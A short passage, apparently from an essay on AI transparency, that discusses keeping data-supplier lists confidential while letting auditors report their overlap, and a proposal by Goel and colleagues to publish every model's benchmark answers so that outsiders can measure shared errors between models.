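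Developers have commercial reasons to keep their suppliers secret, and a full list might help competitors more than users. An auditor who saw two developers' lists could publish how far they overlap without naming anyone. The last row requires no trade secrets. Goel and colleagues urge researchers and developers to release each model's answer to every benchmark question along with its score. Outsiders could then count the joint errors of any two models, even without knowing which contractor, dataset or method caused them.
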